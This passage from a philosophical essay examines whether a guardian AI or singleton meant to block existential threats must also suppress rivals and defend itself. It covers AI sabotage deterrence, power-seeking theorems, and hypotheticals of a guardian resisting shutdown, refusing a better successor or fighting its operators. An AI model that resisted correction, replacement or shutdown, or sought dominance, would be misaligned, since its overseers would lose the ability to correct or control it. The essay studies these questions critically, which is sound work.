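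The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses mathematically. Let V be the value of winning a nuclear war, π the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays in either case. Attacking and waiting are equally attractive when

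V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of 100 for D and 10 for I, a first strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 120. If the chance falls to one in ten, victory must be worth more than 1,000. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes a first strike unattractive. In a race to AGI, the loser has no comparable second strike. If the winner controls its AGI, it dominates the loser in every field, but if the winner fails to control its AGI, both are ruined.

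Sabotage can still deter, but it has to happen before the project succeeds. A nuclear power can absorb an attack and then retaliate, whereas a power that relies on sabotage may lose the ability to stop its rival as soon as the rival finishes. It therefore has to watch constantly and act early, on evidence that may be poor.

Both powers must also keep their own AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security must be strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups, yet weak enough for countries to observe and sabotage one another's work. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreements not to fortify datacentres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. This conflicts with the usual form of the reduction argument, in which an agent blocks threats more reliably the better it defends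 itself. Each power must protect its means of sabotage, but it would destroy the arrangement if it made its own AI projects invulnerable.

### Whether supremacy passes to the pair

A defender of the reduction argument could reply that supremacy has only passed from a single state to a group of states. The United States and China might be supreme together even though neither is supreme alone, and a country such as Brazil might not notice much difference.

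The answer depends on how much the two powers do together. If they only sabotage each other's projects, they make no joint decisions, so they are not a single agency and there is no singleton. Each might also sabotage a Brazilian project, but for its own reasons, and another state with good hackers might sabotage theirs.

The reply is stronger if the two rivals cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and suggest that rivals could share off-switches for their AI projects. A Brazilian company refused chips under such an agreement would have nobody to appeal to. Nobody else could override the two powers on advanced AI, and if others had no means of sabotage, they couldn't correct the two powers either. This resembles Cowen's cartel of protection agencies, whose agreements to keep the peace also let them exclude newcomers.

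Even then, the two governments together gain supremacy over everyone else, but neither gains it over the other. Each can withhold its consent and can still disable the other's projects. If one tried to turn the arrangement into its own empire, the other could resist, whereas no one could if a single government held a decisive strategic advantage. This protects each partner, but it does much less for everyone else, because the two governments might agree on something terrible.

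Hendrycks and colleagues also do not intend the stand-off to last for decades. They hope that prosperity and better relations will eventually allow states to develop a superintelligence slowly, supervise it jointly and agree to share the benefits. The finished system might be able to override both states that built it. Supremacy would then belong to the system or to whoever controlled it, so the example does not show that power could remain divided indefinitely.

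### A shared code and a network of AIs

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another, spreads the power to block threats much more widely. His conditions for universal adoption are that enough agents accept the code and that monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough. To count as a singleton, the code must also be detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across all of society. It could forbid building doomsday weapons and require everyone to act against anyone who tried.

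No follower of such a code needs superiority over every other follower, because a state that started work on a doomsday weapon would face all the others at once. The code works only if those who still follow it are collectively stronger than those who break it, at least in stopping the forbidden act. The first premise therefore holds if the followers as a group do the blocking, but it gives no reason to put a single ruler or machine in charge of them.

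*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a "Multipolar Singleton", in which many superhuman AIs with different goals coordinate globally through constant negotiation and trade. They would watch one another and jointly run an AI police force to stop any of them from growing without limit. The AIs would have to find cooperation beneficial and have a peaceful way to settle their conflicts. The vastness of space might help, since ambitious AIs could expand in different directions without getting in one another's way.

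Suppose ten AIs of equal strength form such a network, and their strength adds up. If three turn rogue, they face seven opponents, but if six turn rogue together, the remaining four cannot stop them. The network therefore can't guarantee safety from every threat, because a majority of its members could override the rest. A single guardian offers no better guarantee, because nobody could stop it if it turned bad. The network at least fails only when several members go wrong at once, though copies of the same AI might well share the same flaw.

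The combined strength of a network of AIs may not be enough to stop one of its members, either. Turchin and colleagues note that one AI could build an enormous nuclear bomb or a lethal virus before the others reacted. Nine honest AIs could not prevent this unless they could see what the tenth was doing. The network would therefore need universal surveillance, and perhaps a ban on private laboratories, even though no member dominated the others. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether it would remain stable, collapse into war between AIs or become a dictatorship of one of them. They describe a balance between just two AIs as only "semi-stable".

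### Stopping every other AI programme

The case for limited vetoes is hardest to defend if a blocker works by shutting down every AI programme except its own. Under the dominance doctrine described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a state that used a decisive advantage to do this would make its dominance permanent. The paper combines other people's views into this doctrine and does not endorse it.

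The reasoning starts with AI systems that can do most of the work of AI research. The leader can use these systems to build better ones, so even a small lead grows. It then uses its AI to develop better missile defences, cyberweapons and swarms of drones, until it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. Finally, it stops their AI programmes so that nobody can catch up and challenge it again.

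In this account, the state already has the means to dominate before it stops the other programmes. The doctrine does not show that a power able to stop AI programmes must already be dominant, and the stand-off between two saboteurs suggests it need not be. But the power to stop other people's research could lead to dominance later. If a blocker's own systems doubled in ability every year while everyone else's stood still, they would be about a thousand times as capable as its rivals' after ten years. By then, a veto that was narrow at first would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, even if nobody had planned it.

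That growth depends on the blocker exempting itself from the ban. Under MAIM, neither power is exempt, so neither can pull ahead while the other stands still. A blocker might also leave most programmes alone. Turchin and colleagues report that the researcher Daniel Dewey distinguishes a proactive AI, which prevents the creation of others, from a reactive one, which only limits them or makes sure they are safe. A reactive blocker might let hospitals and universities develop AI up to some limit, but it would still have to enforce that limit everywhere. Turchin and colleagues say that a United Nations agency with comparable powers over AI would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI".

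A blocker could avoid pulling ahead by halting its own research too. But chips might keep getting cheaper for other reasons, until a small laboratory could build a system as good as the blocker's. The blocker would then have to resume its research or extend the ban to chips.

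## Whether self-defence follows from every mandate

### From a goal to a reason to survive

A blocker that restricts other people's chips so that nobody can overtake it is defending its own position. The reduction argument's second premise is that any mandate, even one to fetch coffee, gives the agent that holds it a reason to defend itself. Omohundro argued along these lines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea to both and borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

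Written out with its conditions, the inference is that an agent has a reason to survive if

1. it has a goal that it could still achieve, or fail to achieve, in the future;
2. it can foresee how its own destruction would affect that goal;
3. its survival makes success more likely; and
4. it tends to do what makes success more likely.

Similar reasoning applies to the other parts of self-defence. If somebody reprograms the robot to make tea, it won't fetch the coffee, so it has a reason to protect its aims. It also can't fetch the coffee with a flat battery, so it has a reason to protect its means of action.

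Each condition can fail. A sprinkler system cannot foresee anything. A satellite whose only task is to send one warning does not need to keep working once the warning has arrived. A fire warden with an equally good deputy does not make the building safer by staying alive. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that inferences of this kind need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two leading accounts supports the alarming conclusions people draw. The warden's case shows one difficulty, because her survival raises the chance of a safe building compared with having no warden, but not compared with having the deputy.

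Bostrom claimed that certain means would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that such means are useful from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world.

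Thorstad is criticising the argument that AI will disempower humanity, but the reduction argument has the same gap between its premise, that self-defence is useful, and its conclusion, that the guardian will permanently prevent anyone from being able to override it.

### Four end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into a theorem. In a small example, an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one end state, or stay on and settle permanently in any one of three others. Nobody knows its goal, so we draw the value of each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. We do not discount the future, so only the end state matters. Each of the four is equally likely to be the most valuable, and three of them require staying on, so staying on is best with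 probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 end states, the probability would be 99/100.

The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximise their average reward over time. For any end state, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. Since an agent can never leave shutdown, most rearrangements make it best to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping away from the ghosts, even if those rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score, because a dead player is stuck on one final screen while a living one can still reach thousands of situations.

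Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across them. They also show that more power is not always worth having. In one of their examples, an agent can take a short route to a position from which it can reach two end states, or a longer route to a position from which it can reach those two and a third. The second position offers more power, but the longer route is best only when the third state is the most valuable, which happens one time in three. A guardian might likewise pass up power that it has no use for.

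The theorem covers perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that it does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. The theorem therefore supports the survival part of self-defence, but does little to connect survival with rival-prevention.

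### A mandate is not a random draw

The figure of 3/4 applies to an AI whose goal is unknown. The drafters of a mandate choose the goal, and their choice can change the odds completely. If the mandate is to prevent plagues, and a plague will come if, and only if, the guardian is off, then staying on is certain to be best. If the mandate is instead to retire as soon as vaccine factories can do the job, and the factories are ready, then shutting down is certain to be best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

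Thorstad thinks we can learn little about any real agent by counting rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that he will commit one. An AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might likewise be unlikely to do harm, even if many rearrangements of its goals would favour doing so.

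He also changes the environment to show how much the result depends on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If nine Dreamland end states replaced shutdown in the small case, staying out of Dreamland would be best only one time in four. A defender of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them similarly. This reply is more plausible, but it means that the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

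Random goals might still matter if a guardian's actual goal drifted from its mandate. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. A guardian trained to stop threats might similarly come to value staying in charge. Thorstad expects such errors to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations. This may be true of errors of understanding, but an agent can understand what its designers meant and still want something else.

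### Predictions about agents with unknown goals

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly selected desires. He finds that she leans towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later, but he finds no bias towards staying alive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, but it accepts this limit and quotes Gallow's conclusion that Sia's odds of choosing to promote her survival are no better than even.

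Part of the apparent contradiction with the small case comes from how one counts the options. Gallow has proved that if Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. In the small case, there are four plans, one for shutting down and one for settling in each of the three other end states. Shutting down is better than any particular alternative half the time, but better than all three only a quarter of the time. Staying on has an advantage because three of the four plans include it, even though none of those plans has an advantage individually. A reader raised the related objection that control over the future would be valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would acquire it early. Gallow replied that he was confident about what he had proved, but not at all confident about what would happen in that situation.

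Two of Gallow's other points matter more for guardians. An agent's goal can be achieved after the agent is gone, just as a person can want something to happen after their death. A guardian that wants there to be no plagues gets everything it wants if the world stays free of them after the guardian is destroyed. Gallow also observes that an agent that dies has not changed its desires, though it hasn't kept them either. A guardian might therefore fight any attempt to rewrite its aims but accept its own destruction, so a reason for one part of self-defence is not automatically a reason for the rest.

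Tarsney defends the link between goals and survival by arguing that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, which leads to roughly the same result as dying. Survival therefore offers every prospect that death does, plus others. These extra prospects never make the agent's best prospect worse and sometimes make it better. If survival expands the agent's prospects in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

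In real choices, though, each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In one of his examples, an agent can have either of two kinds of power over four outcomes. With the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the highest expected value the agent can get with each kind of power is as follows.

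| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A blocker objects only to catastrophes and has no preference among the many futures without one. It therefore has most reason to protect its power to rule out a few outcomes, which is much closer to a limited veto than to world domination. An agent with a mandate to bring about one ideal society would want power closer to world domination.

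Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power lets it both rule out outcomes and bring them about. A singleton might be in this position, so his view gives the reduction argument some support where support matters most. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and for cases where seeking power has serious drawbacks. Both exceptions might apply to a blocker in a world that is already fairly safe.

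He also leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others. If a group of friends will accept whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggests, each has complete power over the order. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, power becomes at least partly a contest. A guardian could therefore have a reason to protect its own power but no reason to reduce everyone else's.

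### Keeping the same aims

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its aims. Suppose the fire warden wants to prevent fires on Monday and takes every step that aim requires, but stops caring overnight. When she walks past a smoking bin on Tuesday, she frustrates no aim she still has. On their argument, she did not drop her aim by failing to take the necessary means to any aim she had at the time.

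*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* distinguishes rationality about means from rationality about ends. If the warden was foolish to give up a good aim, the mistake was about ends. The convergence thesis is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so it can appeal only to rationality about means.

The natural reply is that on Monday the warden wanted there to be no fires on Tuesday, and losing interest made a fire more likely. A critic of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thinks designers will probably build AIs with self-preserving preferences like this, which judge every future state by the AI's current values. The critic's reasons are that humans are roughly like this, that current AIs seem to be a bit like it, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are different. Another reader thought the dispute over the paper was only about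 the word "goal", and that the AI to fear is one that wants something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whatever we call that want.

The critics seem right about many mandates, but it depends on the wording. A mandate to prevent any plague before 2100 includes plagues that would occur after the guardian had stopped caring about them. A guardian that cares about those plagues now has a reason to keep its aims, or at least to make sure that someone else will prevent the plagues. A mandate to follow whatever instructions are currently in force gives no such reason, because new instructions would replace the old ones.

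### A guardian without equals

Goertzel replies to Omohundro that a dominant Nanny has no near equals to compete with. This reply depends on his reading of Omohundro's arguments as "mainly evolutionary". If many systems of similar strength compete to survive, the ones that gather resources and protect themselves will tend to outlast the others, but a Nanny without competitors is under no such pressure. Goertzel also warns against treating the Nanny like a human ruler. Power may corrupt people, he argues, but people are not built to pursue goals rationally, and he sees nothing that would make the Nanny greedy or selfish.

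This is a good objection to the prediction that guardians will evolve a desire for power. It does not affect the argument from goals to survival, which needs no competitors. A robot fetching coffee in an empty building still has a reason not to fall down the stairs, because a fall could stop it from delivering the coffee. The small case also contains only one agent, and staying on is still best in three cases out of four.

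A guardian's dominance affects how often it has to act on its reason to defend itself. If nobody can harm the Nanny, self-defence may take no more than routine maintenance. Goertzel accepts that his reply would fail if somebody got past the Nanny's defences and built an equally powerful AI, or if the Nanny met alien minds. Even a dominant Nanny would therefore have to keep its defences working.

### An AI that refuses to build a stronger one

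In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans accepts that an AI may have an interest in preserving itself, but argues that this need not lead it to seek power. He uses a "jungle" model of the economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. The AI in his model aims to make paperclips and begins with no power to take anything. If each increase in strength brought in more resources than it used up, the AI would keep growing stronger until it had taken everything.

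Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem with the specialist that humans have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would seek power, could use everything the paperclip AI owns, and would be strong enough to take it. If the paperclip AI can make a thousand paperclips with what it has, switching on the specialist would reduce that number to zero, so it leaves the specialist off. It would still switch on an AI that researches better ways to make paperclips, because the research AI would not have the power to seize its resources.

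Gans thinks the paperclip AI could not solve the problem by ordering the specialist to hand over what it takes and then shut itself down. The specialist would stay on as long as it believed that someone might need it again, and it would keep accumulating power as long as it believed that it might need more. An AI with superhuman intelligence might be better than people at writing such orders, but Gans sees no reason to assume that it could control something stronger than itself.

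A guardian in this position would protect itself by refusing to become more powerful. This refusal would prevent rivals, but only those the guardian would have built itself. It would also make the guardian a less reliable blocker. If Neyman's self-improving night watchman could improve only by creating stronger agents with different aims, it would have to risk either losing control to them or being overtaken by outsiders.

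Gans admits that the result depends on the AI needing a separate agent to improve. If a single, integrated AI can improve itself and still commit itself to its original goal, the danger returns. Tegmark stipulates that his Gatekeeper can do this. The model also begins with a powerless AI, whereas a designer might give a guardian cameras and robots from the start. Gans argues that the reasoning also applies to an AI that already has some power, provided that the specialist would end up stronger. The model refutes the claim that every goal gives an AI a reason to seek as much power as it can, but it doesn't remove an AI's reason to survive.

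### How strong the reason is

The second premise is false if "any mandate" means every mandate someone could write. A mandate to send one warning, or to retire when a successor is ready, gives an agent no lasting reason to protect itself, and designers might also build a guardian that accepts shutdown. An open-ended mandate to block threats gives an agent a much stronger reason when nobody else can do the work. A catastrophe could happen in any year, so the guardian's survival continues to matter, whereas the coffee robot's matters for perhaps ten minutes.

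Other reasons can outweigh even a strong reason for self-defence. Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when power would help it. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no grounds to think this more likely than an attraction to power, so Tarsney suspects that the general tendency to seek power would remain. The drafters of a mandate know more about the agent, because they can try to build the aversion in.

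The mandate can also give a reason to yield. Suppose that a guardian cares only about preventing catastrophe, and that its operators want to replace it. The chance of a catastrophe this century is 1 per cent under the present guardian and would be 2 per cent under the replacement. However, fighting off the operators would carry a 3 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war, which would bring the total risk of resisting to about 4 per cent. The guardian should therefore let the operators replace it, even though it is the better guardian. If the replacement would raise the risk to 10 per cent, the same mandate would favour resistance.

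A duty of self-defence would require the guardian to resist in both cases. The goal of preventing catastrophe does not imply such a duty, so the drafters would have to add it, as Neyman did for his night watchman.

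## Whether functions that need each other are the same function

Even if the first three premises of the reduction argument are true, so that a blocker can't stop threats without also preventing rivals and defending itself, these are still three activities. The argument reduces them to one through its fourth premise, that functions an agent can't perform separately are the same function.

However, the dependence runs only one way. An agent could suppress every rival and guard its own machinery for a thousand years while ignoring an epidemic that killed everyone outside. The three functions therefore don't all need each other. The fourth premise would apply to them only if two functions counted as the same whenever one needed the other, but that would make lighting an operating theatre the same function as surgery.

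### Four kinds of dependence

The loosest connection is that one thing is necessary for another. A fire warden has to breathe to fight fires, but breathing is not part of her job. Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to define a thing's function as what it is necessary for. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* explains, Ernest Nagel held that a statement about the heart's function means only that an organism's blood cannot circulate without a heart. Cummins (1975) objected in *Functional Analysis* that an artificial pump can circulate blood too. A person's left kidney also has the function of removing waste from the blood, although the right kidney could manage alone. Likewise, if a singleton had two complete networks of disease sensors, each would have the function of detecting plagues, though neither would be necessary.

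A means is more closely connected to its end. The warden guards her keys so that she can reach the boiler room, but if the residents fitted a door that opened by itself in a fire, she could stop guarding the keys without giving up any part of her job. The connection also has a direction. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that a man turns on a light by flipping a switch but does not flip the switch by turning on the light. A blocker stops threats by staying in power, whereas a dictator might stay in power by stopping threats, because people who feel safe are less likely to rebel. The two rulers would do many of the same things until protecting people no longer helped the dictator stay in power.

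One act can also have two effects. In an example by the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch, lights a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He could have lit the room without alerting the prowler by closing the shutters first. Similarly, a singleton that destroys a hostile state's laboratory may both prevent a plague and weaken a rival. It could have prevented the plague without weakening the rival by vaccinating everyone.

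The idea that one act can have several descriptions also supports the reduction argument. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down, works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She concludes that he performs one action, not four. A singleton's threat-blocking, rival-prevention and self-defence may likewise be three descriptions of one activity.

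But in the passage Pfeifer quotes, Anscombe says that moving the arm is "in these circumstances" poisoning the household. If the water were clean, the same movements would poison nobody. One act can be both pumping and poisoning, even though pumping and poisoning are different kinds of act. Hornsby says something similar about Mary, who turns on a light by flipping a switch. Flipping the switch and turning on the light are two things that Mary does, although her doing one is the same as her doing the other. A mandate is about kinds of act, since it has to cover circumstances that have not arisen yet.

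Anscombe also imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On his account, he intentionally works the pump but does not intentionally poison anyone. She then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by stating it. The same question arises about a singleton that suppresses every rival and claims it is only blocking threats. One way to check is to see whether it stops when suppressing rivals no longer makes anyone safer.

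Some philosophers think the man at the pump performs four acts, not one. Pfeifer, who defends the one-act view, calls them "multipliers". They use Davidson's own test, which says that events are identical only if they have all the same causes and effects. When a man shoots somebody dead, pulling the trigger makes the gun fire, but it sounds wrong to say that killing the victim does, so the multipliers conclude that pulling the trigger and killing are two acts. If they are right, even a single strike on a hostile state might be several acts, and the reduction argument fails. It also fails if the strike is one act, because the mandates that favour it may still favour different acts on other occasions.

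Pfeifer discusses a court case, taken from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, that involves the same problem. A woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar received ten years for manslaughter, seven more for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asks how the last two could be separate crimes if they were not separate actions. One answer is that each law forbids a kind of conduct, and the two kinds differ because some people possess weapons without intending to injure anyone.

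### What a singleton is for and how it works

How many functions a singleton has depends on what a function is. The philosopher Larry Wright gave a short definition, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, quotes. The function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

The definition separates a function from a lucky benefit. Heart sounds, for example, help doctors diagnose disease, but we don't have hearts because they make sounds.

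If people built a singleton because it would stop existential threats, then stopping them is its function on Wright's account. Its guard robots are there because they protect it, so protecting it is their function. After a century, self-defence might also be a function of the singleton as a whole. If a dozen states had tried to destroy it and failed, it would still be there because it defended itself.

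Godfrey-Smith discusses a counterexample that makes this second function doubtful. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and the current would carry the small one away if it didn't. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, but holding it up is hardly its function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids this result by limiting functions to things whose ancestors were copied because of what they did. A machine without ancestors would then have no function, unless its designers' choice counts as a kind of selection.

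The organizational approach to biological functions more readily counts self-defence as a function. In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) describes it as the view that a part can acquire a function by contributing to a complex, organised system and thereby to the part's own survival. A singleton's defences would easily qualify. Garson argues that the approach is too liberal and that three attempts to fix it fail. Even if the approach is correct, it only adds self-defence to the singleton's functions and gives no reason to treat self-defence and threat-blocking as the same function.

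Cummins argues that functions explain how a larger system is able to do something, and he rejects the assumption that they have to explain why something is there. His example is an assembly line, where workers and machines have different tasks. The line makes its product because they use their abilities in the right order, and each worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line does this. Fitting the wheels and painting the doors are different functions, even if the line needs both. If a singleton's product is threat-blocking, its tasks include watching laboratories, disarming rivals and guarding power stations. Cummins's account therefore gives the singleton several functions, whereas the fourth premise would give it one.

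Cummins adds that this kind of explanation is more interesting when the abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind. Saying that the circulatory system is noisy because each part makes its own noise and the noises combine explains very little. If preventing rivals were the same thing as blocking threats, saying that a singleton blocks threats by preventing rivals would explain just as little. The first premise of the reduction argument is worth debating only because preventing rivals and blocking threats are different things.

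Functions in Cummins's sense also depend on which ability one wants to explain. A historian asking how humanity survived might list the singleton's supremacy among the causes. Another asking how the singleton stayed supreme might list its protection of humanity, because grateful people rarely revolt. Both could be right, so there is no reason to call supremacy the singleton's real function and protection a by-product.

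On Cummins's account, something that is not part of a larger system has no function of its own, though its parts may have functions. Humanity could be the larger system for a guardian AI, but Bostrom's singleton of cultures with shared values might have no larger system to serve. Nobody would have designed it for a purpose either. Cummins imagines a similar case, in which a stone falls from a ruined building onto a mosaic and local people use it as a sundial for centuries, though nobody put it there for that purpose.

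Godfrey-Smith argues that Wright and Cummins each describe a real kind of function and that nobody should try to unify them. Wright's functions explain why something exists, while Cummins's explain how a system works. The claim that the function of the sheaths around some brain cells is to let signals travel efficiently over long distances could belong to either kind of explanation. The reduction argument switches from Cummins's kind of function to Wright's, because its premises describe what a singleton must do to work, but its conclusion is about what the singleton is for.

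### A test for comparing mandates

Drafters need a way to compare mandates before anyone builds a singleton. One workable test treats two mandates as the same if they rank the available options alike in every situation they are meant to cover. "Let no fire destroy the building" and "keep the building from burning down" are the same mandate by this test. If one mandate ranks two options equally and another ranks one of them higher, the mandates differ.

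The test applies only to situations the mandates are meant to cover, because a fire warden's instructions are not defective for lacking guidance on holidays. Awkward cases within that scope still count, however. A mandate against every existential threat covers a deadly pandemic even if its drafters were thinking only about hostile states.

The table applies the test to three singletons with pure mandates. The threat-blocker wants existential threats stopped, no matter who stops them. The rival-preventer wants no agent outside its control to be able to override it. The self-defender wants to protect its own existence, aims and means of action. Each may also do what the others do, but only as a means to its own goal. The entries assume the singleton knows the facts, an assumption that matters most in the cases of the benign rival, the successor and the singleton that is itself the threat.

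| Situation | Pure threat-blocker | Pure rival-preventer | Pure self-defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile rival | Disarm it | Disarm it | Disarm it |
| A benign rival | Leave it alone | Disarm it | Disarm it only if it might attack |
| A better successor | Hand over | Refuse, because the successor could override it | Refuse, because it would lose its means of action |
| A pandemic that leaves the singleton untouched | Stop it | No reason to act | No reason to act |
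| A singleton that has itself become the threat | Accept shutdown | Stop anyone from gaining the power to shut it down | Resist shutdown |

### A hostile state

Imagine a state ruled by a cult that wants to end humanity. It is engineering a plague that would kill everyone and building cyberweapons to disable the singleton, which could otherwise destroy the plague before its release. No other country is strong enough to interfere. The singleton can disarm the state now or wait.

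The threat-blocker prefers disarming the state to waiting, because if it waits it will be out of action when the cult releases the plague. The rival-preventer has the same preference because the cyberweapons would let the state override it, and it would disarm the state even if there were no plague. The self-defender also prefers disarming the state, because it wants to avoid being disabled. An observer who saw only the attack couldn't tell which mandate the singleton had.

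The threat-blocker and the self-defender would differ in how they answered if somebody asked them why they were acting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a series of "why" questions can order the descriptions of an action. The man at the pump moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is refilling the water supply. The threat-blocker would say that it is disarming the state to keep working, and that it wants to keep working to stop the plague. The self-defender's explanation would end with keeping itself working.

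The agreement also depends on there being only two options. Suppose the cult offers to give up its cyberweapons under permanent inspection if the singleton lets it release the plague, which cannot harm machines. The rival-preventer and the self-defender could accept, since the state could no longer override or disable them, but the threat-blocker would have to refuse. The three mandates coincide only while the same state threatens both humanity and the singleton, and nobody can remove one danger without the other.

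### A pandemic that spares the singleton

Now imagine that a virus passes from bats to humans and spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Without a vaccine, it will kill so many people that humanity never recovers. Nobody made the virus, and nobody is protecting it. The singleton is a machine with automated power stations and robots that repair its equipment, so it would keep working if everyone died. It has developed a vaccine and can either distribute it or do nothing.

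The threat-blocker must distribute the vaccine. The pandemic leaves the self-defender's existence, aims and means of action intact, so the self-defender is indifferent if distribution uses none of its resources. If distribution uses robots or electricity that it might need later, it prefers to do nothing. The rival-preventer may have a slight reason to let the virus spread, because deaths would reduce the number of people who could build a rival.

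Even if no real singleton could survive without people, as a defender of the reduction argument might object, it could protect itself without protecting humanity. If a machine depended on human engineers, a pandemic would threaten its means of action, so the self-defender and the threat-blocker would both want a vaccine. But the self-defender would need to vaccinate only those engineers and the people who kept them fed and supplied, while the threat-blocker would have to save enough people for humanity to recover. Similarly, the officials of a world government could satisfy a mandate of pure self-defence by moving into sealed bunkers, which would do nothing for the people outside.

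The earlier premises can all be true in this example. The threat-blocker may have to guard its vaccine factories and keep other states too weak to attack them. But it would also have to make and deliver the vaccine, so threat-blocking includes work that is neither self-defence nor rival-prevention.

### Paperclips

Another problem with the fourth premise is that it proves too much. If self-defence follows from any goal, it also follows from the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

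1. Paperclip-making needs self-defence, so they are the same function.
2. Threat-blocking needs self-defence, so they are the same function.
3. Things that are identical to the same thing are identical to each other.
4. Paperclip-making and threat-blocking are therefore the same function.

This is absurd, since the paperclip-maker might dismantle every city for its metal, and the threat-blocker would have to stop it. Two agents with supposedly the same mandate would be fighting over whether humanity should survive. The second premise may be true, since two agents can need the same tool for opposite purposes, but the argument mistakenly treats the tool they need as their purpose.

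A defender could reply that self-defence is more closely connected with threat-blocking than with making paperclips. In a peaceful world, an AI could fill warehouses with paperclips without fighting anybody. But even in a peaceful world, an AI whose function is to block threats could not guarantee to stop every one while a rival could override it. The fourth premise might therefore apply only where the functions are logically connected.

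This reply separates paperclips from threats, but two functions can be logically connected without being the same. A flat figure with three straight sides must also have three corners, yet a carpenter who sands only the sides of a triangular table has not sanded its corners. Similarly, a blocker's guarantee may logically exclude strong rivals, but it also requires the blocker to deal with the virus.

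### Differences that might never appear

The defender's best reply is to drop the claim that the functions are identical and argue that the differences may not matter in practice. People who live under a singleton care about how it behaves. All three singletons will behave alike if the situations that separate their mandates never arise, or if the singleton cannot recognise them. A carefully worded mandate to block threats would then protect people no better than an open instruction to stay in power.

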